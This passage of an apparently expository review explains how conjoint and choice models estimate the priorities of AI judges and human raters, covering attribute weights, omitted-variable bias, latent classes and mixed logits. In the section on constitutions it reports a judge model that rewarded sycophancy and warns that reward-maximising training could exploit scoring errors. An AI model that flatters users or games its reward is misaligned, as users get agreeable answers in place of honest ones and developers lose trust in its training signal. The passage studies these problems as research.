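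Seven people who compared 21 pairs that had divided the AI judges also agreed more on attributes than on overall choices. They agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons and 57.6% of overall choices. But the researchers hand-picked the pairs and two or three attributes for each, so the result shows that hidden consensus can occur among people, but not how common it is.

To estimate priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each judge:

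$$P_j(\text{A}) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_{jk}\, d_{jk}\Big)$$

Here $d_{jk}$ is +1 if judge $j$ finds more of attribute $k$ in answer A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if its replies are inconsistent or undecided. The constant $b_j$ allows for a general lean towards A or B. This is the random utility model from conjoint analysis, simplified so that a slightly warmer answer counts the same as a far warmer one.

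The fitted weights predicted 82.2% of the judges' own choices on average. Estimates from two halves of the data agreed closely for each judge, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Simulated judges with identical priorities would have reached 0.94, so sampling error can't account for the difference. Differences in how judges perceived the attributes can't account for it alone either, because the correlation was 0.58 when the weights were refitted using the majority's attribute judgements for every judge. With those shared judgements, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more to empathy than to correctness.

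Some judges are less predictable from their own attribute scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge's scores on the stated criteria, even with squared terms and interactions, explain from 10% (for one DeepSeek model) to 74% (for GPT-4o mini) of the variation in its overall verdicts.

### Refitting the weights

If judges assess attributes well enough but weigh them badly, a developer can keep their assessments and learn better weights. Cao and colleagues did this by fitting weights to the reference labels in each of the 17 datasets. The labels are human preferences in nine datasets, AI preferences in two and a benchmark's official answers in six. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the pairs in each dataset and tested them on the rest. Agreement with the labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.48% to 71.97%.

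RM-Bench alone contributed a large part of the gain. In the pairs drawn from it, the plainer answer is always labelled as the better one, so a preference for plainness is nearly enough to get every pair right, and agreement rose from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, refitting lowered agreement by 2.35 points on average. The largest judge, Kimi K3, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. It had been very good at finding the right answer, and a weighted sum of 87 comparisons was worse at this.

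The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the judge itself on the labels. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on four judges, using either 256 labels from each dataset or all 35,156 training pairs. The table gives the percentage of held-out labels that each version matched.

| Judge | Original | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
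|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 65.70 | 67.78 | 72.94 | 69.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 66.43 | 70.80 | 73.50 | 71.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 70.96 | 72.46 | 75.65 | 74.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.91 | 64.81 | 70.16 | 68.48 | 72.04 |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges with 256 labels, but fine-tuning did better on three of them with all the labels. Reweighting learns only 87 weights and a constant for each dataset, which helps when labels are scarce. Fine-tuning can also pick up interactions, or priorities that change with the question, but it needs more examples. The researchers ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

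Reweighting requires asking about 87 attributes in both orders, which takes 174 requests for every pair of answers. Using only the six attributes with the largest weights keeps most of the benefit, with Qwen3.5-9B still reaching 70.94%.

### What a fitted weight means

A large weight on empathy means that a judge's empathy comparisons help predict its choices when the other 86 comparisons are held fixed. The weight doesn't show that empathy caused the choices, and Cao and colleagues say the weights describe a judge's behaviour rather than its internal computation.

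The RM-Bench benchmark supplies each good and each bad answer in three styles, which makes nine possible pairings. Using all nine would have made style unrelated to quality, as an orthogonal array would. The JudgeProfile collection only pairs plain good answers with elaborate bad ones, so a regression gives plainness a positive weight even though plainness isn't what makes those answers good. Other datasets may contain similar patterns that are harder to spot. The more verbose answer matches the label 79% of the time in the Nectar dataset but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. The creators of the two datasets also assembled their pairs differently, so this gap may not reflect a difference in taste.

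A randomised design removes this ambiguity. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a language model is the respondent in an ordinary conjoint study. In each of thousands of trials, it chooses among five invented hotels, each with seven randomly assigned attributes that describe its reputation. If it recommends hotels with a certain level of an attribute more often, that level must be the cause, because hotels with and without it don't differ systematically in any other way. In scraped recommendations, by contrast, a good reputation is correlated with quality and demand.

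Randomising one attribute of a free-text answer is harder. A developer could ask a chatbot to rewrite an answer in a warmer tone, but the new version might also be longer. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes sending a request to two models, showing the user one of the two answers at random and asking for a rating. This prevents a model from looking better merely because it received easier requests. But the user still sees a whole answer, so if the longer one is also warmer, the random choice can't separate the effects of length and warmth.

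Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* that even a randomised conjoint study measures the effect of an attribute only while the other listed attributes stay fixed. People may also use one attribute to guess another, such as a candidate's party, and a study that states the party leaves out that part of the effect. Similarly, a citation might appeal to raters mainly because it makes an answer look accurate. If the reward model also includes perceived accuracy, the weight on citations will be small, even though adding citations would win many more comparisons. Aklin and colleagues recommend a second, simple experiment to measure what respondents infer from each attribute.

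### From attribute scores to written principles

Reward models with several named attributes predate JudgeProfile by a few years. HelpSteer supplied attribute scores. In 2024, the reward model ArmoRM combined scores for several objectives using weights that changed with the request, and compositional preference models used people's preferences to estimate weights for a small, fixed set of attributes.

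Scoring attributes separately may be useful because an ordinary reward model does not always learn them well. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to recover each attribute from a reward model's internal features. Its accuracy in telling harmful answers from harmless ones ranged from 54.5% to 90.9% across the models they tested, and they concluded that reward models often struggle to capture several attributes at once.

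Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, kept the neural network but added four measured properties: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request and how closely it matches the request in meaning. Their reported AUC, the probability that the model scores a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each property had only a weak effect on its own, and the improvement depended on their interactions.

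The list of attributes can also come from a document that describes how a chatbot should behave. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used an AI model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored items. They wanted each item to describe a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. For example, giving feedback that is too harsh and giving feedback that is too soft are separate items.

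Some items can't be scored from the answer alone. An answer that agrees with the user may be sycophantic or honest, so the judge compares it with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed. For their experiments, the researchers narrowed the list to 89 items that varied enough to be useful. They had three open models score and rank sets of answers using the constitution as a guide, and fitted weights to predict each model's rankings.

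The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. This would have been hard to notice in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty. They then picked the highest-scoring answer to each request from a fixed set of candidates and fine-tuned Gemma and the two other models on those answers. Afterward, the models' ratings of poems and mathematical solutions depended much less on whether the user claimed to like them. The same was true of their ratings of arguments, a type of text not used in the training.

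This experiment shows that changing a weight in the reward changes the trained model. That holds even if the original weight was not a cause of Gemma's rankings, because the developer sets the new weight deliberately. Changing one weight can affect more than one behaviour. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful and also more harmful. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training which keeps generating new answers to maximise the reward might exploit scoring errors or behaviours that the list omits. Choosing from fixed candidates doesn't test for this risk.

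### Replacing the respondents

If AI judges can score attributes, researchers might also let them make the choices and save the cost of a survey. Hung, Midha and colleagues tested this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), using six published conjoint studies with 13 experimental set-ups in total. They gave five language models the demographic details of each original respondent and showed them the same profiles.

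In every set-up, all five models came close to the proportion of people who had chosen each attribute level. They also usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right. Their estimates of the effect's size were much less reliable. The typical error often exceeded five percentage points, which is about the median effect in highly cited conjoint experiments. None of the models reproduced individual respondents' choices well enough to pass the researchers' test. A model can match the average preference for skilled immigrants and still miss how each person trades skill against country of origin, which is what a conjoint study is meant to find out.

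The effects also changed with the model, often by more than sampling error would explain. Hung and colleagues chose affordable models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best of 2026, so newer ones may do better. But the published results may have been in the models' training data, which would make their performance look better than it is. The studies were about policies and candidates with listed attributes, so they apply to chatbot answers only by analogy.

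Human data about the person or product seems to help. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) builds simulated customers from real people's product reviews. The simulations expressed different preferences when they had access to each customer's own reviews, but responded much alike without it. According to the literature review in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), unadapted GPT models often misestimated what people would pay for a product feature, and sometimes got the sign wrong. Models trained on human conjoint data from the same product category got the sign and rough size right.

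Researchers can also supplement a human survey with simulated choices, as *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) does in a study of vaccines that vary in efficacy, side effects and country of origin. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that one such method, which pools real and simulated choices, improved efficiency by 25 to 80% in two conjoint studies.

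## When an attribute that matters is left out

Even the list of 87 attributes that Cao and colleagues gave their AI judges misses things people notice in an answer. Leaving out an attribute can distort the weights on the others. How it distorts them depends on whether the missing attribute is correlated with those on the list and whether the people choosing can see it.

### Correlated attributes

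Suppose a rater called Ella scores answers out of ten. She adds 1.0 point for each source and 0.6 points for each extra hundred words. The analyst counts the sources but not the words, and in the data each additional source comes with 50 more words on average. Let $x_1$ be the number of sources and $x_2$ the length in hundreds of words. The length splits into a part that rises with the number of sources and a remainder $e$ that is unrelated to it, so $x_2 = d\,x_1 + e$, with $d = 0.5$. Apart from a constant, Ella's rating is then

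$$b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 = (b_1 + b_2 d)\,x_1 + b_2 e$$

A regression on sources alone estimates a coefficient of 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. Statisticians call the extra 0.3 omitted-variable bias.

The estimate of 1.3 is still the best weight to put on sources if the analyst hasn't measured length and only wants to predict Ella's ratings of similar answers. But a developer who tells a chatbot to add a source and keep the length the same will gain 1.0 point, not 1.3. The bias can even reverse the estimate's sign. If each extra source came with 200 fewer words, perhaps because the chatbot cited pages instead of explaining them, $d$ would be −2 and the estimate would be 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so Ella would seem to dislike sources.

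Collecting more data of the same kind or checking held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the new answers have the same correlation between sources and length. The bias disappears if Ella doesn't care about length ($b_2 = 0$) or if length is unrelated to sources ($d = 0$). An orthogonal or randomised design makes $d$ zero for any attribute that it varies independently of the others.

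### Independent attributes in a choice model

If Ella gives ratings and length is unrelated to sources, leaving length out makes her ratings look more erratic but doesn't bias the weight on sources. If she makes choices instead, the omission does affect that weight, because a choice model measures weights relative to the noise, and any omitted attribute becomes part of the noise.

The arithmetic is simplest in a probit, a choice model like the logit but with normally distributed noise. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between answers A and B on attribute $k$, and let the noise in the comparison, $\varepsilon$, have a variance of one. The rater picks A when $\sum_k w_k \Delta_k + \varepsilon$ is positive. Now suppose she also cares about something the analyst didn't measure, which adds a normally distributed amount $u$ with mean zero and variance $v$ to the difference in value, independently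 of the other attributes. The combined noise $u + \varepsilon$ has variance $1 + v$. Dividing by its standard deviation gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k \Delta_k}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst therefore recovers every weight multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+v}$. If $v$ is 1, the factor is 0.71, so weights of 1.5 for a source and −0.4 for each hundred words come out as 1.06 and −0.28. The trade-off between them is still 375 words per source. A logit behaves in much the same way, though the formula is then only approximate.

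These smaller weights predict average choices correctly. If A is better by 1.0 on the measured attributes, the rater picks it 84% of the time when the two answers are equal on the unmeasured attribute, and 76% of the time on average over all pairs. But comparing weights between groups or datasets can be misleading. If the answers in one dataset vary more on an unmeasured attribute, that dataset's raters will appear to care less about every measured attribute.

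Correlation and shrinkage can also occur together. If Ella chose between answers instead of rating them, and the part of length unrelated to sources added a variance of 1, the estimate for sources would be 1.3 × 0.71 = 0.92. This is close to the true value of 1.0 only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

### Guessing the missing attribute

Randomising the profiles in a conjoint study removes the correlation between attributes in the data, but respondents still have their own beliefs about which attributes go together. A shopper who sees only the prices of two breakfast cereals may assume that the more expensive one is better. *Measurement of Price Effects with Conjoint Analysis* (Rao and Sattler, 2007) separates this effect of price as a signal of quality from its effect as a cost.

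The formula for Ella applies here too, except that the slope is one people assume. Suppose shoppers value ten dollars off the price at 1.0 and a one-point improvement in quality at 0.6, and they assume that every extra ten dollars buys half a point of quality. If the survey doesn't mention quality, the estimated weight on ten dollars of price is −1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.7. Shoppers then appear less sensitive to price than they would if they could see the quality.

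Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, call this masking and distinguish it from omitted-variable bias. A study that randomises a candidate's party correctly measures the effect of showing the party, but that effect includes whatever voters infer from the party, so it may not be the effect the researcher wanted to measure. For example, in a survey experiment about a state appellate court, reported in *Party Labels and Vote Choice in Judicial Elections*, showing the candidates' party reduced the effect of their gender.

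To find out how much people infer, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about a fictional country that was developing nuclear weapons. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it wasn't. Both groups then answered questions about ten of its other characteristics. Most of the questions asked about ten years earlier, so that respondents wouldn't treat the answers as results of democracy. If the label had changed only beliefs about democracy, the two groups would have given the same answers on average, but they differed on all ten characteristics. People who had read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and mostly Christian country that was allied with the United States.

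Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking people to think of the situation in the abstract made little difference. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength narrowed the gaps in beliefs about those characteristics and closely related ones, but the groups still differed widely on its region, wealth and religion. Giving an accidental reason for the type of government worked best. An officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy, and the military takes over if the president dies. Since a bullet's path depends on luck, respondents had less reason to infer anything else about the country from its type of government.

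The estimated effect on support for war was similar in all the versions, though slightly larger in the one with the shooting. Many respondents held the extra beliefs, but these didn't change the conclusion. An analyst can't count on this in other studies, and an accidental reason isn't always easy to invent. With chatbot answers, for example, it is hard to think of an accidental reason that would make a citation uninformative about accuracy.

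### Experiments that hide attributes

The shrinkage formula applies when people can see an attribute that the analyst ignores, such as the tone of an answer that nobody scored for tone. In a conjoint survey, the product descriptions usually don't mention an omitted attribute, so it can add variation only if respondents imagine it. Hiding it may even make their choices more consistent.

Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007), in *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments*, tested this with delivered pizzas and packaged juices. For each product, they chose seven attributes to show or hide, such as crust type and delivery time for pizza. They made 32 versions of the survey with different combinations of hidden attributes, so that each attribute was absent from half of the versions. Every version showed brand and price. Eighteen students took each version and said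 whether they would buy each of 32 described products.

Hiding any of the seven pizza attributes made choices more consistent. The estimates imply that hiding the crust made the remaining weights about 30% larger. In a model that treated variability only as differences in taste, students appeared more willing to buy a pizza when they weren't told its crust, and less willing when they weren't told about salad. Both effects disappeared when Islam and colleagues used a model that let consistency change with the information shown. Comparing the raw weights would therefore have mistaken a change in consistency for a change in preferences.

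The juice results were more mixed. Hiding four of the seven attributes clearly made choices more consistent. Students were also less willing to buy when the survey hid the percentage of real juice, and more willing when it hid the packaging, the added sugar or the number of packs. Islam and colleagues suggest that students assumed a low percentage of real juice, as in many products on sale, but they didn't ask the students about this. Their model also can't separate greater consistency within each student from greater similarity between students.

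Islam and colleagues advise against shortening a survey by dropping attributes that may be essential, because including them reduces bias even though it makes choices noisier.

How much noise an added attribute creates depends on the attribute. To measure the effect of adding attributes, Bansak and colleagues first looked for ones that people would not guess from the others. They showed 2,489 people a Senate candidate's party, age and positions on same-sex marriage and health care, and asked them to guess 16 further facts. They kept the five facts for which none of the four listed attributes shifted the guesses by more than seven percentage points. Other respondents then chose between candidates described by the four main attributes and up to 35 extra ones, most of them added later without this test. With no extras, sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen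 by 19.8 percentage points. With up to 35 extras, the effect never fell below 14.7 points.

The decline was steeper for hotel rooms, where the extra attributes were ones guests might care about, such as the pillow material. An ocean view raised a room's chance of being chosen by 17.5 percentage points with no extra attributes, 14.1 points with six and 8.2 points with 18. Some of this decline could be dilution, since 18 more attributes give respondents more reasons to choose one room over the other. But Bansak and colleagues found a similar decline when people rated the rooms, and ratings are less prone to dilution, so respondents probably also paid less attention to the view. For most studies, which use ten attributes or fewer, leaving out something important is likely to do more harm than adding another attribute.

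### An omitted attribute in PRISM

Researchers can use the PRISM survey to test the effect of leaving out an attribute, because participants said what they cared about before they rated any answers from real chatbots. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 participants. Up to four chatbots answered each participant's opening message, so Chen and colleagues could compare answers to the same message.

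They measured 12 features of each answer's text. Seven were meant to capture attributes from the survey, such as factuality and safety, and the other five were properties the survey had left out. A regression estimated how the rating changed with each feature, holding constant the other features, the chatbot that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Survey attribute | Rating points per standard deviation |
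|---|---|---|
| Length | none | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the request | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Phrases that signal several viewpoints | Diversity | 0.65 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | none | 0.19 |
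| Praise for the user | none | 0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Phrases that signal caution | Safety | 0.05 |

Answer length had the largest weight, despite PRISM's 50-word instruction to the chatbots. The median answer had 57 words, and lengths evidently varied enough to matter. A basis of named attributes built from the survey's own list would have left out length, the feature most strongly related to the ratings.

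However, some of the 5.56 weight on length may belong to informativeness rather than to length itself, just as sources picked up some of the weight on length in Ella's ratings. Longer answers may contain more useful information, and the count of numbers and capitalised words is a poor measure of that. Participants saw longer answers as more factual, but this count was almost unrelated to how factual they found an answer. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same chatbot, and there the weight on length was still positive but only 1.84 points.

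### What people say and what they reward

Chen and colleagues then checked whether participants who called an attribute important also gave it more weight in their ratings. They used each attribute's importance relative to the participant's other answers, so that people who rated everything as important would not dominate the result. They tried three ways of measuring the attributes themselves.

With the text features in the table, increasing an attribute's relative importance by one standard deviation changed the weight on its feature by 0.00 points on average. The change was 0.33 points with the second measure, which combined all 12 features according to how well they predicted what participants said they perceived. It was 0.85 points with the third measure, which replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the chatbot that had written the answer. People who said they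 cared about factuality gave higher ratings to chatbots that other people found factual, but not to answers with more numbers and names.

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for this pattern, which may overlap. One is that people have little insight into their own judgements. If this were the only cause, their stated priorities should not have predicted their ratings under any measure, but they did under at least one. Another is that the text features don't capture what people mean by words such as "factual" or "safe". This fits the evidence well, since only coherence and the viewpoint phrases clearly matched the perceptions they were meant to represent.

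The result for other people's opinions might also be a product of averaging. An average over many people is more reliable than a feature of one short text. It may also reflect general quality, since people usually find a helpful chatbot fluent and factual too. Chen and colleagues tested the role of general quality by pairing each priority with opinions about a different attribute, such as the importance of safety with opinions about creativity. The effect fell to −0.06 points, from 0.93 when they analysed this measure separately. General quality therefore can't account for all of the effect, though they accept that the greater reliability of averages may still contribute.

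The remaining explanation is that weights depend on the request. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and rose with the length of the participant's message. A single statement of priorities can't reflect such changes.

This complicates the conjoint analysts' premise that people can't report their own weights. Some of the gap between what people say they value and what they reward comes from the analyst's measurements. An analyst who saw only the result for the text features could easily have blamed the participants for that gap.

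Specific comments were more informative than general priorities. Participants could write open-ended feedback after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched it for requests about length. They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones. People who asked more often for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in these requests. The relationship also held when the requests came only from earlier conversations, so participants weren't just explaining ratings they had already given.

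None of this personal information improved predictions much. A model with the same weights for everybody correctly predicted which of two answers a participant rated higher in 65.8% of held-out pairs. Adding participants' stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, and adding demographic details reduced it by 0.55 percentage points. The written feedback produced the largest gain, 0.13 points. Replacing the shared model with a stronger one that also used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points. About a third of that gain came from fitting the model to comparisons instead of ratings, and the rest came from allowing curved relationships and interactions.

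Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants, especially in the weight on length, so the small gains from personal weights don't mean that people are alike. The median participant had only six conversations, and the weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations were almost unrelated to those from the other half. Simulations showed that so little data would produce this result even if the differences were real. The chatbots date from late 2023 and wrote short answers, so the weights may differ in size for current systems.

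### Checking for omitted attributes

The PRISM results suggest asking raters for reasons in their own words. With a fixed list, analysts can only confirm attributes they have already thought of. When participants rated the listed attributes as reasons for their choice, their answers closely followed how they perceived the chosen response and had little to do with its measured features. In free text, raters can mention length or formatting unprompted. But free text also misses a lot, because people don't mention everything and their comments are hard to analyse automatically. An independent coder's check of a sample of the feedback showed that the search rules had found only about a fifth of the requests about length.

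An analyst who suspects that an attribute is missing can measure it, add it to the model and see whether the model predicts held-out choices better. She should also check whether the other weights change. If sources and length are strongly correlated, adding length to the model of Ella's ratings might barely improve its predictions, but the weight on sources would still fall from 1.3 to 1.0. A better test uses answers from another collection, where sources and length are less correlated. She can also compare the weighted sum with a neural network that reads the full text. If the network predicts much better, the sum lacks either an attribute or an interaction between attributes it already has.

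Randomising the suspected attribute gives stronger evidence, because it removes the correlation with everything else the analyst varies. If the attribute is easy to conceal, the analyst can also randomise whether people see it. Kirkland and Coppock (2017) did this with party labels in *Candidate Choice Without Party Labels*, to test whether voters who can't see a candidate's party rely more on other information, such as political experience. Neither method reveals what people are guessing, so the analyst has to ask them, as Dafoe and colleagues did.

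A learned basis can also miss an attribute that matters. Nobody has to list the attributes, but the basis can be learned only from differences that appear in the data. If every answer in the collection cites a source, the answers in a pair never differ on that attribute, so any weight on it fits the choices equally well. If PRISM's chatbots had all written exactly 50 words, no method could have discovered from those ratings that people score longer answers higher.

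The features the model learns from must also capture the attribute. Suppose two answers are identical except that one says cooked rice keeps for three days and the other says three weeks. If a reward model's internal features are the same for both, it must give them the same score, however many raters prefer the correct one. The raters' preference for accuracy then either adds to the noise or is misattributed to something the features do capture, such as length or a confident tone.

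## Allowing people to weigh attributes differently

Even a model that includes every relevant attribute can mislead if it gives everybody the same weights. Suppose 60% of raters put a weight of +1 on each extra hundred words, and the other 40% put a weight of −1.5 on them. When two answers differ only by a hundred words, the first group picks the longer one 73% of the time and the second group picks it 18% of the time, so the longer answer wins 51% of comparisons overall. A logit model with one weight for everybody would estimate that weight at about 0.05, which wrongly suggests that raters hardly care about length.

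A developer who relies on this pooled weight will always give the longer answer, which matches 51% of choices. If she knew which group each rater belonged to, she could match 77%. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game in which a player picks one of two answers either before or after learning who will judge it. Picking afterwards is never worse on average, and is better whenever some people lean towards one answer and others towards the other.

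Pooling also balances the groups' preferences in a way that nobody has chosen. If the second group's weight were −2.5, raters would pick the longer answer in only 47% of comparisons, and the pooled model would favour short answers even though 60% of raters like long ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares this to a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for trading one person's satisfaction against another's. It adds that pooling can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, a rater who slightly prefers short answers can pull the pooled weight further towards them by picking the shorter answer every time.

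### Latent classes

Kamakura and Russell (1989), in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, divided a market into segments that differed in brand preference and price sensitivity. They used a latent-class logit, which assumes that each person belongs to one of a few unobserved classes and estimates each class's size and weights from people's choices.

Let $\pi_q$ be the share of people in class $q$, and $w_q$ the weights of that class. If a rater belongs to class $q$, the probability of all her choices is the product of the ordinary logit probabilities. Since the analyst doesn't know her class, he averages over the classes:

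$$L_u = \sum_q \pi_q \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{choice}_t \mid w_q)$$

He then looks for the shares and weights that make the raters' observed choices as probable as possible. A common method is to start from a guess and alternate between two steps. In the first, he uses the current shares and weights to calculate the probability that each rater belongs to each class. In the second, he sets each class's share to the average of those probabilities and refits its weights by logistic regression, counting each rater's choices in proportion to her probability of belonging to the class. He repeats the steps until the shares and weights stop changing. Because this method can get stuck at a poor solution, it is sensible to run it from several starting points.

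As an example of the first step, a rater called Farah sees four pairs of answers, each differing in length by a hundred words, and picks the longer answer in three. A member of the first class would make those choices with probability 0.731³ × 0.269 = 0.105, and a member of the second class with probability 0.182³ × 0.818 = 0.005. Multiplying by the class shares of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.063 and 0.002, so the probability that Farah belongs to the first class is 0.063 / 0.065, or about 97%. Her predicted chance of picking the longer answer in the next pair is now 71%, up from 51% before her choices were taken into account.

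This works only if the same people make several choices. If each rater makes only one comparison, a 51% win rate is equally consistent with two opposed groups and a single group of nearly indifferent people. A second comparison per rater would distinguish the two, because raters from the opposed groups would choose the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for nearly indifferent raters.

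### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never makes the best possible fit worse, so analysts penalise models for extra parameters. Two common scores start from −2 times the log-likelihood, and lower scores are better. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the number of observations. Analysts can also compare how well the models predict held-out choices.

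AIC, BIC and held-out prediction don't always favour the same number of classes. *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (2020) analyses 2,600 travel choices by 650 people. With that many choices, BIC's penalty for each extra parameter is about 7.9 points, compared with 2 for AIC. A three-class model had a better AIC than the two-class models and predicted held-out choices better, but a two-class model had the lowest BIC. The researchers also rejected several larger models because they implied that some travellers preferred slower or more expensive journeys.

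Even when the scores agree, the classes need not be real types of people. Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) call actual differences in taste "surely not discrete" and treat latent classes as an approximation. Suppose raters' weights on length follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The longer answer would then win 50% of comparisons, and a rater who judged two pairs would choose the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times in 65% of cases. Both figures are within about a percentage point of those for the two opposed groups. An analyst who fits two classes to these data will find one that likes length and one that dislikes it, and might call them "readers" and "skimmers", although many of the raters hardly care about length.

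Distinguishing a bell curve of preferences from two real types of rater requires many choices per person. If there were two real types and each rater judged hundreds of pairs, raters would cluster around choosing the longer answer 73% and 18% of the time. If preferences followed a bell curve, raters would be spread between and beyond those figures, with no gap in the middle.

### Continuous differences and shrinkage

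A mixed logit replaces the classes with a continuous distribution of weights, $f(w)$, whose general shape the analyst usually chooses:

$$L_u = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{choice}_t \mid w)\, f(w)\, dw$$

As *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine learning* (2023) explains, the latent-class logit is the special case of the mixed logit in which the distribution of weights consists of a few points. A mixed logit is more flexible but harder to interpret. Its choice probability is an integral over the weights that generally has no exact formula, so software approximates it by averaging over many random draws of the weights.

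Hierarchical Bayes uses the same two levels, a distribution for the population and a set of weights for each person, and estimates both together. A typical program draws plausible weights for each person given the current average and spread, then draws a new average and spread given those weights. It repeats this thousands of times and averages each person's draws to estimate their weights. *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* applies the method to surveys that ask each respondent only a few questions, as the credit-card study did.

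The method fills the gaps in one person's data with information about everybody else. This table shows the weight on length that different models would estimate for a rater after four comparisons.

| Longer answers chosen | Her choices alone | Two classes | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | infinite | 0.99 | 1.72 |
| 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | −1.10 | −1.06 | −0.79 |
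| 0 of 4 | minus infinity | −1.46 | −1.72 |

If a rater picks the longer answer every time, her weight estimated from her own choices alone would be infinite, because no finite weight makes those choices certain. With the bell curve, her estimate is 1.72, because larger weights are rare in the population. Farah's estimate from her own choices alone is 1.10, and the bell curve pulls it towards the population average of zero, to 0.79. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It weakens as a rater makes more choices, so if Farah had chosen the longer answer in 30 of 40 pairs, her estimate would be 1.07.

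The two-class model instead pulls each person's estimated weight towards the class weights, so no estimate can go above 1 or below −1.5, however many choices the person makes. Chen (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, points out that such models don't allow for differences within a segment, and that estimates of individual part-worths also depend on the right amount of shrinkage. Too little leaves the estimates noisy, and too much makes a person with unusual tastes look like everyone else.

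### Which approach predicts better

In simulations, the choice between classes and a continuous distribution has made little difference. Andrews, Ansari and Currim generated artificial conjoint data and found that latent-class models and hierarchical Bayes recovered individuals' weights and predicted held-out ratings equally well. Hierarchical Bayes did well even when the simulated people came from separate groups. Goeken reached a similar conclusion about hierarchical Bayes in a later simulation with choice data.

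The approaches differed more in a study of real choices, *Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025). It used an app's records of how 373 people travelled, by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot, to compare a logit that uses one set of weights, a latent-class model with three classes and a mixed logit. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the kind of transport the person actually used.

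| Model | New people | Known people, past trips ignored | Known people, past trips used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Latent class | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| Mixed logit | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.857 |

The mixed logit was the worst model when it had no earlier trips from a person and the best when it did. One observed trip from a new person raised its average probability by 6.2 percentage points, and three trips raised it by 8.9.

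The mixed logit had fitted the original data far better than the simple logit because it accounted for similarities among each person's choices, which does not help predict a single choice by a stranger. The fitting also made the model overstate how much tastes differ across the population. Someone who drives to work, for example, will usually drive home whatever her tastes, and the model can reproduce such repetition only by exaggerating differences in taste. When Hess and van Cranenburgh refitted the same model without information about which trips belonged to the same person, its figure for new people rose to 0.781.

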